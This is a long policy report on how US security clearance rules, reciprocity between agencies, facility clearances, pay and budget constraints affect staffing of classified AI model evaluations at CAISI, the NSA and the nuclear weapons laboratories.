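Theodore Hall, who also passed bomb secrets to the Soviets from Los Alamos, was born in New York and had no relatives in Moscow for anyone to threaten. He was a Harvard physics graduate, still in his teens, when he volunteered his help in 1944. David Greenglass, an American-born machinist at the laboratory, spied for the Soviets too. Strict rules on foreign ties might have kept out Fuchs, but they would have missed Hall and Greenglass and excluded some of the project's most important scientists.

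The leading AI case so far involves a company's secrets rather than the government's. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in 2022, he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account, many of them about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. Meanwhile, without telling Google, he was negotiating a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

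Ding could not have held a clearance, and nothing in the case suggests that anyone threatened his family. He had business ambitions in China. The relevant warning sign was his undisclosed outside work, which Guideline L covers. The professor in Hale's case had reported his outside work. Harvey's decision cites official figures that about 80 percent of federal economic espionage prosecutions allege a benefit to the Chinese state. That is a good reason to worry about China, but an adjudicator cannot use it to identify which Chinese-born engineers pose a risk.

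### Deterrence and discrimination

The strictness may prevent some spying. Foreign intelligence services look for people who have both access to secrets and a weakness to exploit. If Chinese officials know that people with parents in China rarely get clearances, they have less reason to threaten the parents. Harvey similarly wrote that access to secrets could add to the danger for the engineer's parents, so on this view denying him a clearance also protected them.

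SEAD 4 prohibits discrimination based on national origin, and formally the concern is where relatives live. An engineer born in Ohio whose parents had retired to Shanghai would face the same burden, and the Chinese-born engineer's in-laws stopped being a problem once they moved. Critics can reply that the rule still discriminates by origin in practice, since most Americans with parents in China were born there themselves. These applicants also have little chance to prove that they are trustworthy. In a 2019 case involving relatives in Hong Kong, the Appeal Board wrote that the applicant's good character and lack of disloyalty were "beside the point".

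The espionage studies support the claim that spies are more likely than other Americans to have foreign ties. But the studies include no comparison group of loyal employees with clearances, so they cannot show how dangerous such ties are in people who pass the other checks. Even if people with foreign ties are more likely to spy, a rule that screens them out could turn away thousands of loyal people for each spy it stops.

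Suppose that 50,000 of a million cleared people have close family in a hostile country, and that one of them becomes a spy each year, compared with two of the other 950,000. The smaller group is then almost ten times as risky per person. Refusing clearance to everyone in it would stop one spy a year but also exclude 49,999 people who would have kept the secrets. Fuchs's espionage suggests that this could be worthwhile for nuclear weapons designs. It is much harder to justify for a Secret-level cyber test, where the information loses most of its value once the software maker fixes the flaw.

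The government has the records to replace these invented numbers with real ones. It could compare later security violations among people who received clearances despite having parents in China, Russia or Taiwan with those among similar colleagues whose families live in the United States. A low violation rate in the first group would not prove that the refused applicants were safe too, because adjudicators presumably approved the easier cases. But judges disagree about similar families, and the Appeal Board sometimes reverses their decisions, so some approved applicants must closely resemble some who were refused.

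## Moving a clearance between agencies, contractors and companies

AI testers who already have clearances should not need another full investigation when they change jobs. Federal agencies must accept each other's clearances (called reciprocity), normally within five business days. But the rule has many exceptions, and the government has no reliable count of how often agencies refuse. An AI company or nonprofit evaluator also can't sponsor anyone for a clearance until the organization itself has one.

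### The rule and its exceptions

Under SEAD 7, a directive from the Security Executive Agent (2018), an agency must search the government's clearance databases for earlier investigations and decisions. If it finds a decision at the level it needs or higher, the agency must accept it without asking for a new SF-86, reviewing the old file or starting new checks. It may still ask what has changed since the last form and investigate those changes.

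The table lists the cases in which an agency can refuse. The right-hand column applies each one to AI testers.

| Exception | What it could mean for an AI tester |
|---|---|
| New information suggests the person may no longer qualify | A tester has started using drugs since the last investigation |
| The last investigation is more than seven years old | The new agency may still accept it, but must then start a reinvestigation |
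| The clearance came with a waiver or a special condition | If one agency waived a problem because of a specialist's rare skills, the next one can make its own decision |
| The clearance is interim, limited or for one occasion | A tester with an interim clearance may have to wait for the final decision before moving |
| An agency has denied, revoked or suspended the clearance | The tester should normally stay ineligible for at least a year after a denial or revocation |
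| The Bond Amendment bars the person from the material the new job involves | A tester who once spent a year in prison may have a Secret clearance but be refused intelligence material |
| The Security Executive Agent has approved extra requirements for the new agency | The tester may face additional checks |

The seven-year limit fits badly with continuous vetting. DCSA has stopped nearly all periodic reinvestigations, so a tester who got a clearance in 2019 may never have another full investigation. The Security Executive Agent can set a different limit, but the Department of Commerce's *Investigative Reciprocity*, which covers CAISI, still describes acceptable investigations as "generally no more than seven years old".

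An agency that requires a polygraph can't refuse a transfer just because the person has not taken one. It has to make a preliminary decision on the existing clearance and then schedule the test, and its final decision depends on the result. It must accept an earlier polygraph if the type and age meet its requirements. If no earlier polygraph qualifies, the agency may also review the investigation file and ask for updated information, so it can reopen questions that another agency had settled.

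After a clearance transfers, its holder still needs separate approvals for intelligence material (SCI), special access programs and nuclear weapons data. *Security Clearance Reciprocity*, from the industry association INSA, criticizes some agencies for judging the same investigation twice by the same standard, first for Top Secret and then for SCI.

The five-day limit does not cover polygraphs, additional checks or the time an agency spends obtaining the old file, which the agency that has it should provide within ten business days. An agency can therefore meet the limit while the researcher waits for months. SEAD 7 gives the researcher no right to appeal, and the Security Executive Agent settles disputes only between agencies.

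The rules are looser for visits. An agency must accept an active clearance for a meeting or an exchange of information, even if the investigation is old or the clearance came with a waiver. The visit rule doesn't cover interim clearances, task forces or temporary assignments to another agency. A weapons scientist could attend a classified meeting on AI testing, but would have to go through the normal transfer process to join a task force on the same subject.

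### Leaving a cleared job

People who leave a cleared job lose access to classified information, but they usually remain eligible for it for a while. Since April 2026, DCSA has kept Defense Department personnel and contractors' employees in continuous vetting for 45 days after they leave, according to its *Continuous Vetting updates with DISS release 14.5* (2026). If no new employer has taken over the record by then, the checks stop. Eligibility continues unless there is unresolved negative information, and a new cleared employer can restart the checks without another SF-86.

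A person who has been out of cleared work for 24 months generally has to go through the clearance process again. *Does Your Security Clearance Expire When You Leave the Military?*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, attributes this limit to a Defense Department manual. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reinstatement of access authorization* sets the same limit for that agency's clearances. ClearanceJobs reported that a DCSA official said the limit could rise to three years.

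An AI company without a facility clearance cannot take over the records of a tester who joins its safety team. A tester who returns to classified work after two and a half years would probably have to wait for a new investigation and decision.

A company with a facility clearance can keep former testers eligible for much longer. It may keep an eligible employee on its records without current access, as long as it reasonably expects the person to need access again. The employee must still report foreign travel and other matters, take yearly training and update the SF-86 every five years. Contractors may not build a "cache" of cleared employees in case they need them later, but DCSA's *Management of the Defense Information System for Security (DISS)* explains that this ban applies to people who have no current eligibility.

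### One researcher, three moves

Suppose an American AI tester at a defense contractor has a final Top Secret clearance with no waivers, based on a three-year-old investigation. The tester moves to CAISSI, then to a nuclear weapons laboratory, and then to the National Security Agency (NSA).

The Commerce Department should accept the clearance for the CAISI job within five business days. It also has to decide whether the tester is suitable for federal employment, and the five-day limit does not apply to that decision. According to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024), OPM officials said an agency can accept an earlier suitability decision only if the core duties of the two jobs match. The main databases don't record those duties. Commerce might therefore have to review the old investigation for suitability even after accepting the clearance.

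The tester could also lose access to classified information at CAISSI if the new post involves only unclassified evaluations.

Three years later, when the tester moves to the weapons laboratory, the investigation is six years old and still within the limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of eligibility for access to classified information for contractor employees* requires the same level of investigation for Top Secret and Q clearances, so the Energy Department should not need a new one. But the department still has to approve access to nuclear weapons data under its own Q procedures.

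The move to the NSA two years later is the most likely to restart a review. By then the investigation is eight years old, so the NSA could refuse to accept it unless the Security Executive Agent has set a different limit. The tester would also need approval for access to intelligence material and, if the job requires one, a polygraph. The NSA could then question the tester again, with no fixed deadline, about drug use or foreign friends that earlier adjudicators had accepted.

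Each of these employers also relies mainly on a different database. Defense contractors' records are in the Defense Information System for Security, Commerce would mainly use the Central Verification System, and the NSA would use Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' database. Officials can open Scattered Castles only in a SCIF, a secure room approved for intelligence material.

### Why agencies do not always accept each other's clearances

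For its January 2024 study of reciprocity, GAO examined data from DCSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Agency for International Development and the Department of Veterans Affairs. It also surveyed 31 agencies, all of which replied, and 600 contractors, 293 of which replied. The samples were not representative, so the results describe only the organizations that replied.

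Of the 31 agencies, 17 said that distrust of other agencies' vetting affected their decisions at least occasionally. One agency objected that some agencies grant access to intelligence material without requiring a clean polygraph result. Another thought agencies applied the guidelines inconsistently and perhaps subjectively. ODNI officials told GAO that some agencies reinvestigate people or judge their cases again before accepting a clearance, which breaks the rules.

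News coverage made the distrust sound more common than it was. Government Executive reported that more than half of the agencies did not grant reciprocity quickly because they did not trust each other's investigations. But 12 of the 17 agencies said distrust "rarely" affected their decisions, while four said "sometimes" and one said "often".

Poor records seem to be a bigger problem. Twenty-eight agencies had found incomplete information in the databases, and 19 of them ran into it at least sometimes. Twenty-two of the 31 agencies named incomplete or inaccurate records as their most significant challenge. Six said intelligence agencies do not enter polygraph information in Scattered Castles. An AI tester who has already passed a polygraph could face delays, or even a second test, because the new agency cannot see the result.

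Agencies often try to fill these gaps by contacting the person's previous agency. Thirty of the 31 said they did this. Of the 30 that answered a question about response times, 23 said replies were late at least occasionally. ODNI gave GAO conflicting accounts of whether such contact is part of the process. In January 2023 its officials said they were working to improve communication between agencies, but in July they said sharing information was not part of reciprocity.

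GAO could not determine how often agencies refuse to accept a clearance. DCSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not reported their refusals to ODNI. ODNI first gave GAO fiscal year 2019 data from 16 agencies, then found data from 43, and it had no complete list of the agencies that were supposed to report. These data cannot be used to estimate how often agencies refuse to accept AI testers' clearances.

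Of the 109 contractors with recent experience of reciprocity, 66 were somewhat or extremely satisfied. But 40 of the 48 that answered a question about delays said agencies rarely or never told them where a request stood. Without that information, a contractor can't tell its client whether an AI tester will start next week or in three months.

GAO made eight recommendations, and GAO's website still lists all of them as open. Six are for ODNI:

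- check the reliability of agencies' data
- address the distrust between agencies
- help agencies get access to secure rooms
- make clearance records complete and accurate
- clarify whether agencies may contact a person's previous agency
- keep contractors informed about delays

ODNI officials said in December 2025 that they were working on all six recommendations. Earlier, ODNI had said that regular updates for contractors were infeasible because of the number of requests, although two agencies told GAO that they already sent them. OPM has partly carried out the other two, which concern suitability records and information sharing. In July 2026, GAO again urged ODNI to improve the record systems (*Priority Open Recommendations*, 2026).

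### The two-day transfer time

The official transfer times look much better. DCSA (2021) reports that its transfers took an average of 65 days before 2020, and that a redesigned process cut the average to two days by summer 2021. The Performance Accountability Council reported a slight increase, to as much as two days, for April to June 2026.

That figure covers only transfers within the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. It would probably apply to an engineer moving between defense contractors, but it would not cover any of the AI tester's three moves, because each crosses from one department to another. The council publishes no equivalent figure for the rest of the government but plans to add one when the new computer system, NBIS, can collect the data.

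Under the same reform, DCSA is combining vetting records in a single database called the Low Side Repository ("low side" means an unclassified network). The Performance Accountability Council had scheduled transfers to be added in June 2026. But in its report for the quarter ending that month, the Council expected DCSA to close the remaining gaps, including those affecting transfers, by September. DCSA was also due to add records in September for people returning to government work, then spend the rest of the year fixing unexpected problems.

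The new database should help most with moves such as the one from a contractor to CAISSI. It may do less for a move to the NSA, because ODNI officials told GAO that the intelligence agencies do not plan to use NBIS. A shared database also won't help if an agency can see the full record but distrusts the agency that made the decision.

### Clearing an organization

A company, university or nonprofit needs a facility clearance before its staff can see classified information on a contract. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets the conditions. A government agency or a contractor with a facility clearance must sponsor the organization, which can't apply for itself. The organization must also need classified access to meet a government requirement. The sponsor can act while organizations are still competing for a contract,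 so a newcomer does not always have to win the contract first.

To hold a facility clearance, an organization must be based in the United States and exist under US law. Its senior manager, security officer and insider threat official all need personal clearances. A small evaluation group run by a green card holder would therefore probably have to put a citizen in charge of the classified work, perhaps through a separate company. A university research group is usually not a legal entity, so the university would need the facility clearance.

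The government also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to determine whether a foreign interest could use its power over the organization to gain access to classified information or disrupt a classified contract. The review considers shareholdings, loans, contracts and income from abroad. An evaluator that earned most of its money from a foreign government could face questions even if Americans owned all of it.

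Foreign investment doesn't automatically disqualify an organization from holding a clearance. If a foreign investor has too few votes to elect a director, the board may only need to pass a resolution that keeps the investor away from classified information. If the investor is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company, the company usually needs a formal agreement and at least one cleared American as an outside director. If the investor effectively controls the company, the restrictions are tighter, and the government may have to decide that access to Top Secret material, intelligence or nuclear weapons data would serve the national interest before allowing it.

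Some organizations avoid part of this problem by setting up a subsidiary that works only for the US government, according to the law firm guide *Facility Security Clearance Basics* from Cooley GO. An AI company could do the same, but the subsidiary would still need access to the company's models and to people who understand them.

An organization with a facility clearance needs separate approval to keep classified material on its premises, and intelligence material has to stay in a SCIF. Testing an AI model also requires computers that are approved for classified data and powerful enough to run it. A small evaluator could avoid building any of this by sending its staff to work in an agency's secure rooms, if the agency has space.

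### What this means for independent evaluators

METR, based in California, and Apollo Research, founded in London, are two of the best-known organizations that test frontier models from outside government. The rules forbid contractors to advertise a facility clearance, so the lack of an announcement would not mean that either organization lacks one.

Neither needs a clearance to test a model with unclassified questions or publish the results. To see classified questions under a government contract, either would need a sponsor and a facility clearance. A purely British organization could not qualify. An American subsidiary of a British parent could apply but would face the foreign ownership review.

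An agency can request a limited facility clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract, but it has to explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk. This might suit a one-time evaluation, though the evaluator would still have to meet the other conditions, including having cleared managers.

An agency could also hire one of the evaluator's researchers as its own consultant and handle that person's clearance directly. A cleared contractor can also sponsor consultants, who generally have to do their classified work on its premises. Either arrangement avoids clearing the whole organization, but the researcher could not discuss the classified results with uncleared colleagues. The evaluator therefore could not check the researcher's conclusions, and it would be hard to call them the organization's independent judgment.

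The sponsorship rule also limits independence. An AI evaluator that suspects a classified government test is flawed cannot apply for access to check it without a sponsor, which must be an agency or cleared contractor that wants the test checked. The rule keeps down the number of places that hold secrets, but it also lets the government and its contractors decide which outsiders can examine their work.

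## The US testing center: hiring for classified evaluations

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, employs only US citizens. In 2026 it advertised at least two jobs that were open only to people who already had a TS/SCI clearance, so applicants could not be hired first and cleared later. By the end of September, none of its six teams was hiring for either classified or unclassified work.

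### A small center with changing leaders

The center opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but still test models for safety and vulnerabilities. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, reported that the center's duties that year included making voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen assignments, from measurement research to national security evaluations. The center took its present name in 2026.

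The center's budget is small for its workload. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress who wanted more money for NIST put the agency's last appropriation at $1.85 billion, including $10 million for the center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the center's funding for this year at about $15 million, which includes this year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

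NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the teams as small but gives no headcount. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overhead, the $15 million budget would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing, outside experts or test questions. The real number is probably well below that, unless other parts of the government pay some of the staff.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. CyberScoop reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would serve as the center's acting head, and he was still doing both jobs in early November. Other employees have left, but nobody has published how many.

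In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the center's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. Some critics fear that the White House will soften the center's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money.

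### Borrowed experts and the May 2026 agreements

The center makes up for some of its shortage of specialists by borrowing them. It convenes a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from several agencies. NIST said in May 2026 that evaluators from across the government may take part in the center's tests and that they regularly give feedback through TRAINS.

Working with other departments can give CAISI the expertise that classified tests require. A chemist who studies nerve agents for another department probably has a clearance already and can tell whether a model's answer would work. CAISI's engineers can run the model and check that the test is sound, without either group having to learn the other's field.

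Borrowing staff doesn't remove the clearance problem, because the engineers still need clearances if the questions are classified. An outside member's clearance may have to go through the normal transfer process. Members also have jobs at their own agencies, and a cyber specialist from the National Security Agency (NSA) is likely to be busiest when a powerful new model arrives.

In the same month the center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements build on partnerships it had announced earlier and then renegotiated, and they let the government test models before and after release. Companies often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. This matters because a model with its usual safeguards may refuse a question about poisons, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could answer it.

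The agreements also support testing in classified environments. A classified test has to run on approved computers because uncleared employees might be able to read classified questions in the logs on a company's ordinary servers. The agreements establish whether a company will allow such a test, but someone still has to find cleared people to run it.

### What the job notices require

NIST's notices divide the center's jobs into two groups. The table compares four of them. The citizenship requirement applies to all four.

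| Job | Clearance needed to apply | Main experience required |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber specialist | Current TS/SCI | At least a year of advanced work such as finding software flaws or writing code to exploit them |
| Lead for chemical and biological evaluations | Current TS/SCI | At least a year of applying biology or a related field to security tests of AI systems |
| Research scientist for AI in real-world settings | None mentioned | At least a year of specialized experience, including AI evaluation and peer-reviewed publications |
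| AI research scientist, December 2025 | None mentioned | Expertise in evaluation methods |

NIST says the duties of the cyber job "require immediate access to classified intelligence". It uses the same words in its notice for a *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, posted in May 2026. In both notices the clearance is a "selective placement factor", a condition that applicants must meet whatever their other qualifications.

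The clearance requirement rules out many people who could do the work. An American who tests models for biological risks at an AI company and has never worked for the government cannot apply. Neither can a former intelligence analyst who joined a startup three years ago and whose eligibility has lapsed. It is unclear whether an analyst who left last month can apply, because the analyst may still have eligibility but not current access, and NIST does not define "current" in the notice.

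The biology job probably has fewer qualified candidates. Applicants need a TS/SCI clearance and experience testing AI systems for chemical or biological dangers, a specialty only a few years old. Many of these specialists work for companies and nonprofits that may have no way to sponsor a clearance. The most likely candidates already work at intelligence agencies, national laboratories or defense contractors.

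The cyber notice is less restrictive in that it doesn't require experience with AI. NIST seems to have decided that teaching a cleared hacker about language models is easier than getting a clearance for a machine-learning engineer. The armed forces and intelligence agencies train people in offensive cyber work, so cleared hackers should be more common than cleared specialists in biological tests of AI.

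Suppose 100 people in the United States have the right experience for the biology job. If half are citizens and a tenth of those citizens have current TS/SCI clearances, only five can apply. If NIST offered to sponsor a clearance for the person it chose, it could consider all 50 citizens, but that person might wait eight months to see the classified material. These numbers are invented, and NIST has not published how many people applied.

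NIST has a reasonable argument for accepting the smaller pool of candidates. The biology lead has to coordinate evaluations with other agencies and interpret the results for national security, and someone who could not read the relevant intelligence until the following winter would be a poor choice to do that now. A large team could give a new lead other tasks in the meantime, but a small one may have nobody to fill in.

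Hiring people who already hold clearances fills CAISI's vacancies quickly but adds few cleared AI testers to the government as a whole. If CAISI recruits someone from the NSA, the NSA has to replace them. If it recruits from a defense contractor, the contractor may have to wait while another employee goes through the full clearance process.

The research jobs draw on a different group of people. For the post on AI in real-world settings, NIST requires a record of peer-reviewed publications and an advanced understanding of generative AI. These requirements suit people from universities and companies, but would exclude many cleared cyber specialists, whose best work may be too secret to publish.

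The research post does not require a clearance, but its applicants, like those for the cyber post, still have to pass a drug test, disclose their finances and be suitable for federal employment. Someone who uses marijuana legally under California law could therefore be turned down for a job at the center's San Francisco office even if the work involves no secrets.

### Guest researchers

Some people work with the center without being employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits among the ways to take part. The Applied Systems team also takes part in a research associateship program run through the National Academies, which takes applications in February and August.

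These arrangements might be open to foreign researchers. On its careers page, NIST applies the citizenship requirement to employment and does not mention the nationality of guests, so it is unclear whether a German or Indian specialist could join an unclassified project, or on what terms.

Guest status would not help with classified work. A foreign guest could not hold a clearance, and the rare permission that lets a non-citizen see specified classified information excludes intelligence information. At most, the guest could improve the software or statistics for an unclassified version of a test, and cleared staff would run the classified version. An American guest without a clearance would face the same limit until an employer or agency sponsored them for a clearance.

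### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, assigned most of the authority over the new classified cyber tests to agencies other than the testing center. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' advanced cyber abilities. They had to consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST.

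The benchmark is supposed to identify "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities exceed a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department representatives. The Commerce Department is not on that list, so CAISSI can advise on how to build the test, but the order gives it no formal part in deciding which models qualify.

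This arrangement favors people who already work in intelligence. NSA employees need TS/SCI clearances for their ordinary work, so the agency can assign them to the benchmark without waiting for new clearances. An AI specialist who joins the NSA to help may have to pass a polygraph as well as completing the clearance process.

The NSA's role could grow further. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency was playing a key part in the voluntary testing program, though its deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

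The other two agencies in charge have less to offer. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. DiMolfetta reports that CISA's acting director is prioritizing operational teams and regional staff as the agency rebuilds its workforce. Hiring for the benchmark may therefore not come first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and does not make clear who should do technical work such as developing the benchmark.

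Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These partners, which might include companies that run power grids or banks, get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses. The public release may come later still, but news reports often did not clearly distinguish the two releases. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

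The order does not require developers to take part, and it rules out using this framework to create a licensing system. It doesn't limit the testing to government employees, but anyone who helps write, run or score a classified benchmark needs a clearance. An independent evaluator would therefore need a sponsor and probably a facility clearance.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centers such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already do defense work in secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. However, the extra step would take time, and the framework gives the government at most 30 days with each model.

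### The halt to public reports

In the same month, officials including Cairncross told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The instruction is not in the executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report of June 9, the pause was to last while the government carried out the order. The center could still test models and share results within the government.

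Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House on June 26 to let the center publish as much as possible and work alongside the NSA. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) argues that open findings help outside researchers and warn companies about weaknesses in Chinese models. Members of Congress were asking about the missing reports in August. In November, the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research, a slight overstatement since the center invited comments on draft guidance that month.

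A halt to publication differs from classification because uncleared employees can still work on an unpublished evaluation if the material is not classified. But outsiders can't check the results, and researchers at the center lose one of the main ways to build a reputation. This could make the research jobs less attractive to the people NIST wants, who need a publication record to apply.

The government has released little about the new framework either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. So outsiders cannot tell how many people work on the benchmark, which clearances they need or whether the agencies met the August deadline.

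### Eight months for a clearance, 30 days for a test

Contractors wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, so an employer that applies on April 1, 2026, would get a decision on November 30. AI models become considerably more capable in that time. METR, an evaluator in California, reported in November 2026 that models' "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

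A wait of 243 days is about eight months. In that time, the length of task a model can complete doubles about 2.2 times, growing by a factor of 4.6 to 4.7. If the best model in April could complete four-hour tasks half the time, its successor in November could do the same with tasks of nearly 19 hours. Test problems that were difficult in April might be too easy by the time the new tester could see them.

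The 243-day average covers contractors' employees. CAISI's staff are federal employees, so the lower average for the whole executive branch is a better guide to their wait, although it leaves out the slowest cases. The table repeats the calculation with that average and with the official target.

| Waiting time for a Top Secret clearance | Days | Decision on an April 1 application | Growth in AI time horizons |
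|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' average, summer 2026 | 243 | November 30 | 4.7 times |
| Executive branch average, April to June 2026 (projected) | 146 | August 25 | 2.5 times |
| Official target | 75 | June 15 | 1.6 times |

All of these waits are longer than a 30-day test window. Even the official target is more than twice as long, and the separate approval for intelligence material could lengthen the wait. The 90-day window in the earlier draft would have been long enough only if agencies had met their target, and would then have left 15 days for testing.

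An agency that starts clearing people when a model arrives will almost always be too late, so it can staff the test only with people who already have clearances or the few who get interim access in time. The benchmark's deadline also left too little time for a typical new clearance. At the average processing time for contractors, someone who applied on the day Trump signed the order would get a decision on January 31, 2027, six months after the benchmark was due.

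Growth in time horizons is weaker evidence of a staffing problem than the 30-day window. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so they are more relevant to cyber tests than to chemistry or biology tests. A good engineer is also still useful after the models improve, and cleared colleagues can update the questions in the meantime.

The wait for a clearance matters most when an agency suddenly needs more people. Once cleared, a tester can work on every test that follows, so a center with steady staffing could plan around the delay by hiring eight months ahead. But CAISI has not had steady funding or leadership, and agencies cannot clear outside specialists just in case they need them.

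### Why the center has so few people

Clearances cannot explain the whole shortage. On September 30, 2026, NIST listed all six of the center's teams as "not hiring at this time", including Applied Systems and Partnerships, which do much of their work in the open. If slow clearances had been the only obstacle, NIST could have kept hiring for research jobs that don't require a clearance.

Low pay is a more obvious explanation. NIST offered $121,785 to $197,200 for the biology job, and NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gives a range of $120,579 to $195,200 for the research job it advertised in December 2025. AI companies can generally pay experienced researchers more. NIST's two ranges differ by only about 1 percent, so it does not seem to pay extra for a clearance, although defense contractors and other agencies compete for people who have one.

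Pay could explain why good candidates turn the center down or leave it, but not why NIST stopped looking for candidates. Some people will also accept a lower salary for things they can't get elsewhere, such as early access to models from several competing companies.

The ordinary federal hiring process is the weakest explanation for any difficulty in filling these jobs, because NIST advertised the cyber, biology and real-world research posts under direct-hire authority. Agencies can use this authority when there is a severe shortage of candidates. It lets NIST choose any qualified applicant without ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans. However, a new employee may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the government certifies in writing that keeping the person is in the public interest. That is a significant risk for someone leaving a secure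 job in industry, and it may deter some applicants.

The budget explains much more. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year for its assignments related to AI readiness, more than five times its current budget. Representative Jay Obernolte put the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Both favor a larger center, and IFP's estimate depends on how thoroughly the center should do each task. But even half of IFP's figure would be almost three times the current budget. A draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

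Politics has made the shortage worse. Between April and November the center lost two directors, had to stop publishing its reports on models, and faced losing three senior officials to the White House. A researcher who received an offer that summer could not know who would be in charge by winter or whether anyone outside the government would see the results. The administration also gave the cyber benchmark to other agencies. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials thought this duplicated work the center was already doing.

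Budget and politics are therefore probably the main reasons the center as a whole is small, though it is unclear which matters more because NIST has not explained the hiring stop. Clearance requirements better explain shortages on particular classified tasks, since NIST refused to consider uncleared applicants for the cyber and biology jobs. NIST could test this by publishing how many people applied for each job, how many it rejected for lack of a clearance, and how long it took to fill the post.

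More money would help fill research jobs sooner than jobs that require a clearance. If Congress gave the center $84 million in January 2027, NIST could begin filling its research posts that spring, but a new cyber tester who needed a first clearance might not see classified material until the fall.

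## National laboratories: many cleared staff, fewer AI specialists

The Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories could probably staff a classified AI test faster than CAISI. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia together employ about 42,000 people, many of whom already have clearances and know how weapons work. But their staff figures don't show how many employees understand frontier AI models. In the best-documented nuclear evaluation so far, an AI company did the machine-learning work.

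### Staff, expertise and computers

Sandia National Laboratories had 16,320 employees at the end of September 2025, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had 9,340 on 1 October, according to its *Lab at a Glance* (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory employed 16,487 people in fiscal year 2025, but its web page *About the Lab* gives a workforce of about 14,150. The larger figure may count everyone the laboratory paid during the year.

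These counts don't separate people with clearances from people without, but an old audit gives a rough idea of the share. In fiscal year 2007, about 9,200 people held clearances at Livermore and Sandia's California site, according to the Department of Energy's *Inspection Report*. The two sites now have about 11,100 employees, so the same number of clearances would cover most of them today, although the 2007 count may include outside contractors.

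Weapons designers can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb would work, which few people outside the laboratories can do. Livermore also has a forensic science center and a facility for dangerous pathogens and toxins, so its expertise extends to chemistry and biology. Its El Capitan supercomputer was the fastest in the world in November 2025. Horizon notes that the department's laboratories were also the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

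Secure workspace may be scarcer than computers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) is planning an office building with modern classified workstations for about 800 weapons staff and senior leaders, and calls it "critically needed". The project was still at the design stage in fiscal year 2026. A new AI testing team would have to compete with the weapons program for secure rooms.

### How a laboratory employee gets a Q or L clearance

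Laboratory staff work for the companies that run the laboratories, but the government decides who gets a clearance. Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process* describes the steps. A new employee has to prove US citizenship within three working days, pass a drug test and fill in the security questionnaire. Sandia then sends a request to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons program.

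The NNSA orders a background investigation from DCSA, the FBI or another authorized agency. NNSA officials then review the report and decide the case under the thirteen guidelines of SEAD 4. If the investigation found nothing of concern under those guidelines, the officials must grant the clearance. They tell Sandia the decision but not the reasons.

The NNSA decides laboratory employees' clearance cases, so unlike defense contractors' employees, they don't have to wait for DCSA's adjudicators. They still depend on DCSA's investigators.

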